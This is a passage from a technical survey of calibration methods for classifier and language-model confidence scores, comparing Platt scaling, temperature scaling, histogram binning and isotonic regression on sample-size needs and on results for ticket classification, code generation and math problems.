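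*Probability calibration*, the guide in the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, still gives the figure of about 1,000. In *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020), Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues put the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000, especially for maps without a fixed shape.

### The sampling error of one bin

Part of the reason is that the standard error of a histogram bin's output is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the bin's true accuracy and n is the number of labels in it.

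| True accuracy in the bin | 10 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

With ten labels, a bin whose answers are right 70% of the time can easily return any value from 0.4 to 1.0. With 200 labels, it will usually return a value between 0.64 and 0.76. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

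If n labels are spread evenly over B bins, each bin has n/B of them, and the mean squared sampling error is about B × p(1 − p)/n. For a typical error of ε, a developer therefore needs about

n = B × p(1 − p)/ε².

For histogram binning with ten bins, an accuracy of 0.7 and a target error of five percentage points, the formula gives 840 labels. A standard approximation for logistic curves gives the same formula for Platt scaling, with the number of bins replaced by the curve's two parameters, so 168 labels are enough. This holds only if the true relation between confidence and accuracy follows a logistic curve. If it doesn't, some error remains however many labels there are.

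Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the same rates, B/ε² for histogram binning and 1/ε² for Platt scaling and similar curves, and propose a hybrid that needs about 1/ε² + B. It splits the calibration set into three parts:

1. The first part fits a curve, such as Platt's.
2. The second part sets the bin edges so that each bin gets the same number of the curve's outputs.
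3. In each bin, the third part supplies the average of the curve's outputs, which becomes the bin's output.

In step 3, histogram binning would average the labels instead of the curve's outputs. Labels are all 0 or 1, while the curve's outputs within one bin might all lie between 0.68 and 0.72, so a few answers are enough to estimate their average. But the result then depends on the curve. By the theorem, its squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus ε². In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images and 100 bins per class, the hybrid had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

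Kumar and colleagues bin the curve's outputs to measure the remaining error. An ECE over wide bins averages scores that are too high with scores that are too low, so their errors cancel. For a Platt-scaled classifier on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins gave at least twice that. Unlike token probabilities, stated percentages largely avoid this problem because they take so few values that an analyst can check each one separately.

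A developer may want a guarantee for every bin instead of an average. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove one for bins with equal numbers of answers. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the share of right answers among m labels misses the true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With B bins, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most B times as large. Setting that chance to α and solving for ε gives

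ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2m) ), where m = ⌊n/B⌋ − 1.

The difficulty is that the same answers set the bin edges and fill the bins, so they might not be independent. Gupta and Ramdas show that once the edges are known, the answers between two edges behave like independent draws. Only the answer that marks the edge is lost, which accounts for the −1. The theorem assumes that no two scores are equal, so ties between stated percentages would need to be broken at random.

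At α = 0.1, a 90% guarantee, 200 answers in four bins give an ε of 0.21, which is too loose to be of much use. Getting every one of ten bins within 0.1 of its true accuracy takes about 2,900 answers. A weaker guarantee, that the output for a random new answer is within 0.1 with 90% probability, takes 1,500. An earlier proof, which used half the answers to set the bin edges and half to estimate the accuracies, required 17,500. These are worst-case figures. On real data about credit-card defaults, 500 cases were enough for the weaker guarantee, or 1,000 when the data was split in this way. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 answers, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which is fewer than many developers use by default.

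### Laya and its four kinds of question

Khan and Misri ran the corresponding experiment on text in November 2026. Laya, their option-picking model from the previous section, is an encoder with 421 million parameters, so it reads its input in one pass and generates no text. It therefore produces its scores differently from a preference-tuned chat model, and those scores are wrong for different reasons.

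The test set has 1,065 items from seven smaller sets, including support tickets to sort into twelve topics, hardware faults, urgency ratings, customer sentiment and questions in twelve languages. A language model wrote each item to fit a chosen label, then labelled it without access to that first label. Khan and Misri dropped the items where the two labels differed. A second model's labels matched 94% to 99% of the final labels, depending on the set. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the first model's labels, and real tickets are probably messier.

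Khan and Misri divide the questions into four buckets by type and number of options, and fit a separate map for each. These buckets are groups of questions, unlike bins, which are ranges of scores.

| Bucket | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE possible by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 11 or more options | 270 | 0.722 | 0.947 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
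| Urgency ratings | 89 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.960 | 0.843 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The last column is needed because even a perfectly calibrated score has an ECE above zero in a small sample. Khan and Misri simulated such a score 300 times for each bucket and used the ECE that only 5% of the simulations exceeded as the threshold. The two small buckets show no clear miscalibration, and the largest is barely above its threshold. The serious problem is in the questions with many options, where confidence is 22 points above accuracy.

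The ECE of all 1,065 items together is 0.073, low enough to pass many checks, but the average of the four buckets' ECEs, which Khan and Misri call the macro-ECE, is 0.143. They attribute the difference to cancellation, since the largest bucket is underconfident and the next largest overconfident. Cancellation does hide a large error in the pooled figure, but it accounts for about half of the difference. Weighting each bucket's ECE by its number of items gives an average of 0.107. The rest of the rise to 0.143 comes from giving the 25 yes-or-no items as much weight as the 681 in the largest bucket, which also makes the macro-ECE quite noisy.

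Correcting all the items with the best single temperature, 2.43, raises the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. That temperature is a compromise between 4.20, which suits the questions with many options, and 0.75, which suits those with three to five.

### Error on the fitted answers and on new ones

Khan and Misri used cross-fitting to test the maps on answers that had not been used to fit them. They divided the items at random into five parts, fitted a map for each bucket on four of the parts, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until every item had a corrected score. This way, all 1,065 items count towards the result without any item influencing its own corrected score. The table shows the macro-ECE when a map is fitted and scored on the same items, the macro-ECE after cross-fitting with one random division, and the average after cross-fitting with ten.

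| Map, one per bucket | Same items | Cross-fitted, one division | Cross-fitted, ten divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.143 | |
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
| Histogram | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.074 |

A map's optimism is its error on new items minus its error on the items it was fitted to. Khan and Misri calculate it from the single division and get −0.001 for the temperature, 0.043 for Platt scaling, 0.059 for the histogram and 0.108 for isotonic regression. They conclude that maps with more parameters fit more noise. That division was unlucky for Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Averaged over ten divisions, the optimism is 0.004, 0.011, 0.076 and 0.074, in the same order. These averages still support the conclusion, but Platt scaling is now much closer to the temperature than to the two flexible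 maps, and isotonic regression is no worse than the histogram.

A developer who checked calibration only on the items used to fit the maps would choose histogram binning or isotonic regression and expect perfect calibration, but the actual macro-ECE would be about 0.075.

In small buckets, isotonic regression can also output exactly 0 or 1, which happens when the lowest group contains only wrong answers or the highest only right ones. After cross-fitting, this happened to all 25 yes-or-no items and to 40% of the urgency ratings, but to none of the questions with many options. An automated rule would treat such a score as certainty. Khan and Misri recommend limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98, or using a temperature instead.

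Platt scaling can fail in small buckets too. The runaway slope mentioned earlier arose in a bucket where the score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the slope added 0.061 to the cross-fitted macro-ECE. Since macro-ECE is an average over four buckets, an increase of 0.24 in one bucket's ECE would be enough to cause that rise.

### Labels per bucket

For the learning curves, Khan and Misri limited the number of labelled items that each bucket could use for fitting, and averaged the results over eight random draws. They counted a map as good enough when its macro-ECE on the other items fell below 0.093, which is 65% of the uncorrected value. The totals in the last column depend on the bucket sizes, because a small bucket runs out of items before reaching the limit.

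| Map | Labels per bucket | Total labels, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 40 |
| Platt | 20 | 80 |
| Histogram | 40 | 140 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 250 |

These numbers are far below 1,000 because the task is easier. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana asked when isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling, whereas here a map only has to remove a third of an error that was large to begin with. Khan and Misri's histogram code requires at least ten items per bin, so with 40 labels it makes four bins, and each output has a standard error of about 14 points. Such a rough map is good enough only because the uncorrected scores in one bucket are off by 22 points.

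Temperature scaling also has two advantages in this comparison. First, it uses the probabilities of all the options and the identity of the right one, while the other three maps use only the top probability and whether the answer was right. Second, the worst bucket's overconfidence comes partly from a stored temperature of 0.5 in the released model, which doubles the scores for questions with many options. A single parameter is enough to undo that. Only three of the 33 versions of the model that Khan and Misri tested needed a large correction in this bucket. A chat model whose overconfidence has other causes may well need more than ten labels.

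Platt scaling overtakes temperature scaling at 40 labels per bucket. With a limit of 320 per bucket, its macro-ECE is 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling. Only the largest bucket has that many items to fit on, so this result uses roughly 630 labels in total. Platt scaling gains most on the questions with many options (0.029 against 0.068) and on the urgency ratings (0.064 against 0.128). Khan and Misri did not investigate why. The intercept may be the reason, since it lets Platt scaling lower a whole bucket's confidence as well as stretch or compress it. In the bucket with many options, the fitted slope of 0.25 and intercept of −0.45 reduce the median confidence from 0.999 to 0.78.

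The lead may be smaller than it looks, because the four maps have similar Brier scores. For the single division, Khan and Misri report 0.169 for the temperature, 0.170 for Platt scaling, 0.171 for the histogram and 0.173 for isotonic regression, against 0.184 without correction. All four maps achieve most of the possible improvement, and the choice between them matters less than fitting each bucket separately, since a single temperature for all the items has a Brier score of 0.219. Kumar and colleagues' point about wide bins also applies, because the macro-ECE uses ten bins per bucket and can understate the error of a smooth curve.

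Each map needs its own labelled answers, so the number of labels limits the number of buckets. Within the bucket of three to five options, confidence is 22 points too low for Japanese and 15 points too high for Arabic, which would justify a map for each language. But splitting the bucket by language would leave fewer labels for each map and for each bin within it.

### What the correction does for a ticket desk

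Suppose a company wants to answer tickets automatically as long as no more than 10% of those answers are wrong. Khan and Misri chose the lowest confidence cut-off that met this target on four parts of the data and applied it to the fifth.

| Rule | Items answered | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, uncorrected confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, a temperature per bucket | 46.3% | 10.5% |
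| One cut-off per bucket, uncorrected confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

A single cut-off on uncorrected scores has to be high enough to exclude the confident mistakes on questions with many options, and it then excludes nearly everything else. Fitting a temperature for each bucket solves this, but so does setting a separate cut-off for each bucket without calibration. The map hardly changes the order of items within a bucket, so its main effect is to put the buckets on a common scale. A company that only needs a yes-or-no decision can therefore skip the map, but it needs one if it also wants to use the probability itself, for example to weigh the cost of an error against the cost of a review. Neither solution met the 10% target reliably. The separate cut-offs met it in four of ten random splits, and the single cut-off on corrected scores met it in none.

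### Leaving out a whole dataset

Random divisions put items from the same source in both the fitting and test data, which makes the test easier than real use. Khan and Misri therefore also fitted the temperatures on six of the seven sets and applied them to the seventh, for each set in turn. The macro-ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 for the random division. Calibration improved on five sets but worsened on the questions in twelve languages (from 0.058 to 0.092) and the urgency ratings (from 0.143 to 0.156). The correction helped 21 of the 33 versions of the model, compared with 31 with random divisions. Thirty of the 33 versions are retrained variants of the same model, so they are not independent tests.

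Some of this loss may come from a lack of labels rather than a change of task. Of the 89 urgency items, 78 come from one set, so only eleven remain to fit on when that set is left out. All 25 yes-or-no items come from a single set, so their bucket has no labels when that set is left out. If the bucket keeps its uncorrected scores, the macro-ECE rises by about 0.02, which is most of the difference between 0.073 and 0.099. Khan and Misri ran this test only for the temperature, so it is unknown whether Platt scaling would keep its lead on a new source.

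Putting the tickets in capital letters lowered accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the macro-ECE to 0.260. A histogram fitted on the normal text reduced the macro-ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map gave 63% of the improvement that refitting gave.

### A much larger comparison without language models

One small synthetic pool isn't enough to show which map is best. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared many more methods in *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments on tables of data and on images, though not on language models. They ranked the methods by how often each had a better Brier score than another method on the same experiment. For yes-or-no problems, the three best were Platt scaling on log-odds and two close variants that add a third parameter. This fits Laya's results at the larger sizes.

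The flexible maps did worse than in Laya's case. On the largest group of yes-or-no problems, 832 experiments with conventional classifiers, the binning methods and Platt scaling on raw probabilities made the Brier score worse. Those classifiers were already fairly well calibrated, so a map could improve them only a little and its sampling error mattered more, as in the curves from 2005, whereas Laya's scores were bad enough that every map helped.

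The binning methods did rank well when Berta and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins. They argue that this measure favours maps with a few fixed outputs and does not count the loss of distinctions between answers. Flexibility itself was not the problem, since a spline, a smooth curve that can take almost any shape but is penalised for bending, came fourth. A version of isotonic regression that joins the centres of its steps with straight lines also beat the standard one.

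## Code generation: rescaled sequence likelihood and collapse to the base rate

Generated code is easy to label as right or wrong, because a computer can run it against tests. Confidence is harder to score, because sequence likelihood measures how predictable a program's text was to the model, and a program made of highly predictable tokens can still give the wrong result.

### Three coding tasks

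Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, applied Platt scaling to GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, models that are now several generations old. The models did three tasks:

- **Line completion:** filling in a line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects.
- **Function synthesis:** writing a short function from a description, with 164 problems from a set called HumanEval and 880 from one called MBPP.
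- **Program repair:** correcting one-line bugs, with 120 from Defects4J and 3,000 from ManySStuBs4J.

Code counted as correct if it passed the tests. ManySStuBs4J has no tests, so there the fix had to match the original programmer's exactly.

Two of the scores were the average and the product of the token probabilities. For the others, the model took its own code as input and either gave a percentage or answered "True" or "False" to whether the code was correct. For the true-or-false question, the score was the probability of "True". Spiess and colleagues cross-fitted each curve, using four fifths of the answers at a time. The average ECE over all combinations of model, task and score fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

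### Skill score and collapse

That drop says little by itself, since a constant score can also have an ECE of zero. Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks, because the score of a constant, p(1 − p), depends on the base rate p. It is 0.20 when 72% of the answers are right and 0.06 when 6.5% are. The skill score measures the improvement over that constant:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p)).

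Perfect predictions have a skill score of 1, always predicting the base rate has a score of 0, and anything worse than that has a negative score. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

Suppose two models each write 100 patches, 20 of them correct. Each gives 50 of its patches a confidence of 0.95 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.85.

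| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 0.95 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Right at 0.85 | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE before Platt scaling | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skill before | −3.08 | −3.00 |
| Output for 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Output for 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| ECE after | 0 | 0 |
| Skill after | 0 | 0.09 |

Model A is equally accurate at both levels, so the best slope is zero. The intercept, ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386, then turns every score into 0.20. Spiess and colleagues call this collapse to the base rate "bucket collapse" because every answer lands in the same ECE bin. Model B's scores carry information, and Platt scaling keeps it. The ECE is the same for both models before and after the correction, so it doesn't distinguish them.

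The skill of 0.09 follows from the three-part decomposition of the Brier score. Once a calibration map has removed the miscalibration penalty, skill equals the resolution term divided by p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. Model B's two accuracies each differ from the base rate by 0.12, so the resolution is 0.12² = 0.0144 and the skill is 0.0144 / 0.16 = 0.09.

### Where rescaling helped

The results for GPT-3.5 with the product of the token probabilities follow the same pattern. Spiess and colleagues omitted the ECE after scaling wherever the skill was below 0.05, because a low ECE would be misleading there.

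| Data set | AUROC | Skill before | Skill after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| HumanEval | 0.77 | −1.70 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MBPP | 0.70 | −2.50 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Defects4J (repair) | 0.54 | −0.63 | −0.05 | 0.28 | omitted |
| ManySStuBs4J (repair) | 0.61 | −0.50 | 0.03 | 0.25 | omitted |

Skill before scaling mostly reflects how far off the scores were. On HumanEval, the product of the token probabilities is close to zero because a whole function has many tokens, yet 65% of the functions were correct. Skill after scaling depends on the AUROC. On repair, the scores barely separated good fixes from bad ones, so Platt scaling raised the skill only to about zero. The best repair results were borderline, with Codex reaching 0.05 on ManySStuBs4J and GPT-3.5's "True" probability scoring 0.05 on Defects4J both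 before and after scaling.

Stated percentages did worst. After Platt scaling, their skill was 0.02 or less for every model and data set.

The definition of "correct" also made a large difference. After scaling, the skill of GPT-3.5's product score was 0.38 when a completed line had to match the original exactly and 0.07 when it had to pass the tests. The product is the model's probability for one exact string, so it is better at predicting whether that string matches than whether the code works. About half of the lines that passed the tests differed from the original.

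GPT-3.5's "True" probability for line completion had no skill, even after Platt scaling. Its skill rose to 0.15 when the prompt included five similar earlier completions, each marked right or wrong. Five random examples had no effect.

The fitted curves also depended on the task. When Spiess and colleagues swapped the GPT-3.5 curves for the "True" probability between the two function-writing sets, the average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But applying the line-completion curve for the product score to function synthesis lowered the skill from 0.12 to −1.28 and raised the ECE from 0.08 to 0.54. A very small product is usually a sign of a doubtful line, but a whole function may have one just because it is long.

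### The same collapse in later models

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, repeated the test with four open code models of seven or eight billion parameters. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, which require calls to many software libraries. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of its average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061, but a constant prediction of 6.5% would also score 0.061, and the skill was 0.001. Across all four models, two data sets and four confidence scores, the highest skill after either Platt scaling or isotonic regression was 0.041.

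The same problem occurs when scoring single lines. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used token probabilities to predict which lines of a generated program would have to change in a minimal fix. For GPT-4o, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.29 to 0.01, but the skill was only 0.03. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.01 and the skill was 0.01.

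### Scoring a patch by its least likely token

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also studies program repair but uses a different score. A patch mostly copies existing code, and the model is nearly certain of each copied token. Suppose a patch has 50 tokens, 49 with a probability of 0.99 and one, the actual edit, with a probability of 0.30. The arithmetic mean is 0.976 and the geometric mean is 0.967, both only slightly below the 0.99 of a patch with no doubtful token, whereas the minimum token probability is 0.30.

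Lin and colleagues tested this score on 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also tried two more complex scores based on several low-probability tokens, but the plain minimum did best overall.

| Task | Answers for fitting | Answers for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Program repair: fix code that breaks a programming rule | 1,917 | 777 |
| Vulnerability repair: fix code that breaks a security rule | 1,615 | 1,041 |
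| Code refinement: revise code to satisfy a reviewer's comment | 1,917 | 900 |

The study used up to three definitions of a correct revision. An exact match is identical to the reference solution apart from spacing. Edit progress only requires the revision to be closer to the reference than the original code was. The third definition, used only for vulnerabilities, counts a revision as correct if it removes an automatic code checker's warning without causing a new one.

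Lin and colleagues measured collapse by bin coverage, the number of the ten equal-width ECE bins that contain at least one corrected score. They count a coverage of one as collapse and report no ECE or Brier score in that case.

On program repair with exact match, the geometric mean collapsed for three of the 14 models after Platt scaling and covered two or three bins for the rest. The minimum covered five to nine bins, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.07, and had the lowest Brier score for every model. For CodeLlama-70B, the geometric mean had a slightly lower ECE than the minimum, 0.03 against 0.04. But its Brier score was 0.24, the same as always predicting that model's accuracy of 40.5%, whereas the minimum scored 0.20, a skill of about 0.17. The published Brier scores and accuracies imply a skill of 0.06 to 0.32 for the minimum across the 14 models, so Platt scaling can work on program repair.

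Most of the minimum's success is in predicting whether a patch's text matches a reference. When an automatic checker decided whether a vulnerability was fixed, the minimum collapsed to the base rate for two models, and its skill for the other twelve was within about 0.05 of zero. Studies of newly written code also found little benefit. Gros and Devanbu used the minimum for lines of code, but after rescaling it was essentially equivalent to the arithmetic or geometric mean. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested the average of the least confident 10% of tokens, and its skill never exceeded 0.041.

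### When the fit causes the collapse

Some of the collapses may come from the way Lin and colleagues fitted the curve. Their formula uses the raw score instead of its log-odds. Averaged scores lie close together near 1, so the curve has to be very steep to separate them, but their logistic regression penalises large slopes.

For example, suppose half of 1,900 answers have a score of 0.95 and an accuracy of 20%, and the other half have a score of 0.99 and an accuracy of 40%. Without a penalty, the slope on the raw score is 24.5 and the outputs are 0.20 and 0.40. With scikit-learn's default penalty, the slope is only 3.3 and the outputs are 0.29 and 0.31. If the scores are first converted to log-odds, the required slope is 0.59, so the same penalty hardly matters and the outputs stay at 0.20 and 0.40.

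The results on code refinement fit this explanation. The averaged scores ranked correct revisions above incorrect ones better than the minimum did, so they carried at least as much information. Yet when correctness was judged by exact match, the geometric mean collapsed to the base rate for six models and the minimum for none. Lin and colleagues note that the slope needed for the averaged scores conflicts with the penalty. On program repair, the minimum also gave the better ranking, so the penalty does not explain all of its advantage there.

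The example also shows a weakness of bin coverage. Outputs of 0.31 and 0.39 count as a collapse because they share a bin, but the closer outputs 0.29 and 0.31 do not, because they fall into different bins. Coverage also ignores how many answers each bin holds. It is a useful warning sign, but skill measures the loss more directly.

### A separate curve for each cluster

In code refinement, the fitting and test data also came from different sources. The answers used for fitting came from a noisy collection of GitHub reviews that Gemini 2.5 Pro had filtered, and the test questions came from a hand-checked set that the same model had reworded. Even with the minimum token probability, the ECE after Platt scaling was mostly above 0.14. With the geometric mean, no rescaled score for CodeLlama-70B was above about 0.24, although 52% of its revisions matched the reference. Collapse gives a low ECE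 only if the base rate is the same in the fitting and test data. Here the scores had collapsed to a much lower accuracy than that of the test set, and the ECE was 0.31.

Lin and colleagues suspected that one curve could not suit every kind of revision, and fitted several:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt and its answer into a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A second program compresses the list to 20 numbers, and the raw confidence is added.
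2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups answers that lie close together and leaves isolated ones as outliers.
3. Each cluster gets its own Platt curve.
4. A new answer joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour and uses that cluster's curve. If it counts as an outlier, it gets either the output of the single overall curve or its uncorrected score.

With the minimum token probability, the best settings produced between 3 and 13 clusters. On program repair, these settings lowered the ECE by at most 0.05 and the Brier score by at most 0.02. The gains were larger on code refinement, where the ECE for edit progress fell for 12 of the 14 models. For CodeLlama-7B, the ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22, which raised the skill from −0.13 to about 0.08.

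These figures are optimistic, because Lin and colleagues tried 60 combinations of cluster settings and fallback and reported the ones that scored best. That selection alone could produce many of the small gains on program repair, but the larger gains on refinement are harder to explain that way. In all but four of the refinement cases, however, the best setting left the scores of outliers uncorrected, so part of the gain came from not using a curve fitted to the wrong base rate.

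In a further experiment with two models, 20% to 40% of the refinement test set, or 180 to 360 labelled answers from the new task, was enough to find good settings. A developer with that many answers could also fit a single new Platt curve to them, without any clusters. Spiess and colleagues found that Platt scaling can reach positive skill with a little over 64 answers.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression on the same scores

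Spiess and colleagues avoided both methods because they expected overfitting on the few hundred examples available for function synthesis. Lin and colleagues repeat that warning but also tried both methods with the minimum token probability on the two best models for each task. The table gives the ECE and Brier score for one model per task, with a single map for the whole task.

| Task, model and definition of correct | Platt | Histogram | Isotonic | Temperature |
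|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, CodeLlama-70B, exact match | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.24 |
| Vulnerability repair, Llama-3.1-70B, edit progress | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.04, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.22 |
| Code refinement, CodeLlama-70B, exact match | 0.21, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.21 |

In the full comparison, replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression typically changed the ECE by 0.01 to 0.03 and the Brier score by no more than 0.01. Bin coverage sometimes fell by up to three bins. The choice of score mattered far more than the choice among these three maps.

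Temperature scaling was much worse on the two repair examples because it has no intercept. On refinement, the missing intercept probably helped, because an intercept carries the base rate of the fitting data over to the test set.

Lin and colleagues attribute the good results of the flexible maps to their larger training sets, and the sampling-error formula for histogram binning supports this explanation. Fitting ten bins on n answers lowers skill by roughly 10/n. With 1,917 answers, the loss is 0.005, too small to show in Brier scores rounded to two decimals. HumanEval has only 131 answers for fitting at a time, so the loss would be about 0.08, half of the best skill that Spiess and colleagues obtained there. Their caution was therefore justified for HumanEval, but hardly for line completion or ManySStuBs4J, which had about 1,600 and 2,400 answers for fitting.

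Rathnasuriya and Yang's results show the effect of size more directly, because they used both Platt scaling and isotonic regression on two sets of different sizes. With about 300 answers for fitting, isotonic regression's skill averaged 0.012 lower than Platt scaling's over 16 combinations of model and score. With about 900, it was 0.004 lower. Isotonic regression overfit more on the smaller set, but both differences are small, and neither map had much skill that overfitting could reduce.

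## Mathematics problems: token probabilities close to one

Token probabilities have a different weakness on mathematics problems. A model normally writes out its working before the final number, so the number is already determined when the model states it. After writing "8 − 7 = 1", the model only has to copy the 1 into its answer line, and that token gets a probability close to one even if the problem called for addition.

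*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) traced this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer, 3 inches, rose as the reasoning converged on it and ended up higher than when the model answered directly. Reasoning tended to make answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it improved accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports near-constant scores for many instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions too, though the Mistral family is an exception.

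### Five models and three problem sets

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested whether calibration maps can correct such scores. They used five open models with three to eight billion parameters and three sets of word problems. GSM8K has grade-school problems that take several steps (7,473 for calibration and 1,319 for testing), SVAMP has simpler ones (700 and 300), and GSMHard repeats GSM8K problems with larger numbers (919 and 400).

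They compared three main scores:

- **Answer tokens:** the average probability of the tokens in the final number.
- **Whole sequence:** the average probability of all the tokens, including the working.
- **Self-check:** the true-or-false question from the code experiments, scored as the probability of "True" divided by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False".

The table gives the ECE for eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem set, using the arithmetic mean for the answer tokens.

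| Model and problem set | Accuracy | Answer tokens, uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature | Self-check, uncorrected | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.057 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
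| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.315 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.285 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Ma and colleagues call both the temperature column and the last column "Platt scaling", but they fit the usual two-parameter curve only to the self-check. For the answer tokens they use temperature scaling, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also describes as a simple extension of Platt scaling.

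On the answer tokens, isotonic regression has a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations. On the self-check, Platt scaling does better than isotonic regression in eight combinations, does worse in six, and ties in one. Isotonic regression therefore has a clear advantage here over temperature scaling, which lacks an intercept, but not over Platt scaling.

The whole-sequence average had a lower uncorrected ECE than the answer tokens in every combination. Ma and colleagues plotted its running value through Llama-3.1-8B's solutions. The curves for right and wrong solutions start together and then separate, because small differences in probability add up over many tokens. On GSM8K, the uncorrected average has a Brier score of 0.131, while always predicting the base rate scores 0.145, so the average has a skill of 0.10. The answer tokens reach only 0.08, even after isotonic regression.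 But the whole-sequence average is also overconfident on harder problems. On GSMHard, its mean is about 0.81, while only 35% of the answers are right. Isotonic regression lowers the ECE there from 0.457 to 0.055.

Some of the error left after correction does not come from the maps. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECE after isotonic regression is between 0.054 and 0.062 whichever score is used. Sampling error can't explain this, since 7,473 labels determine the base rate to within about half a percentage point. The most likely explanation is that the model's accuracy differed between the calibration and test problems. The calibration problems come from GSM8K's public training split, which developers often use to train models, so the model may have been more accurate on them.

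### When every score is one

If a model gives every answer a score of exactly 1, all the answers fall into one ECE bin with confidence 1, so the ECE is one minus the accuracy. The Brier score is also one minus the accuracy, because the squared error is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one.

Both Qwen models give their answer tokens probabilities very close to one. Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 0.810 on GSMHard, and the ECE and Brier score of its answer-token scores are both 0.190. Across both models and all three problem sets, the ECE is within 0.001 of one minus the accuracy.

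A calibration map can do little with scores this close to 1 except replace them with the base rate. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cuts the ECE by 74% and the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.217, but a constant equal to the test accuracy would score 0.210. On GSM8K, the Brier score after either map is 0.059, and the constant would score 0.058. The scores collapse to the base rate, as they did with code, and the percentage reductions in ECE do not show this.

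DeepSeek-R1-8B's self-check has the same problem, although Platt scaling reduces its ECE by 90% to 95%. The fitted slopes are between 0.02 and 0.07, so the curves are nearly flat. The GSM8K curve maps a score of 0.9 to 0.64 and a score of 0.9999 to 0.72.

### A slope of −0.30

For Qwen3-4B's self-check on SVAMP, Platt scaling fitted a slope of −0.30 and an intercept of 6.02. The curve therefore falls as the self-check becomes more confident:

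| Self-check score | Log-odds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.990 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.963 |
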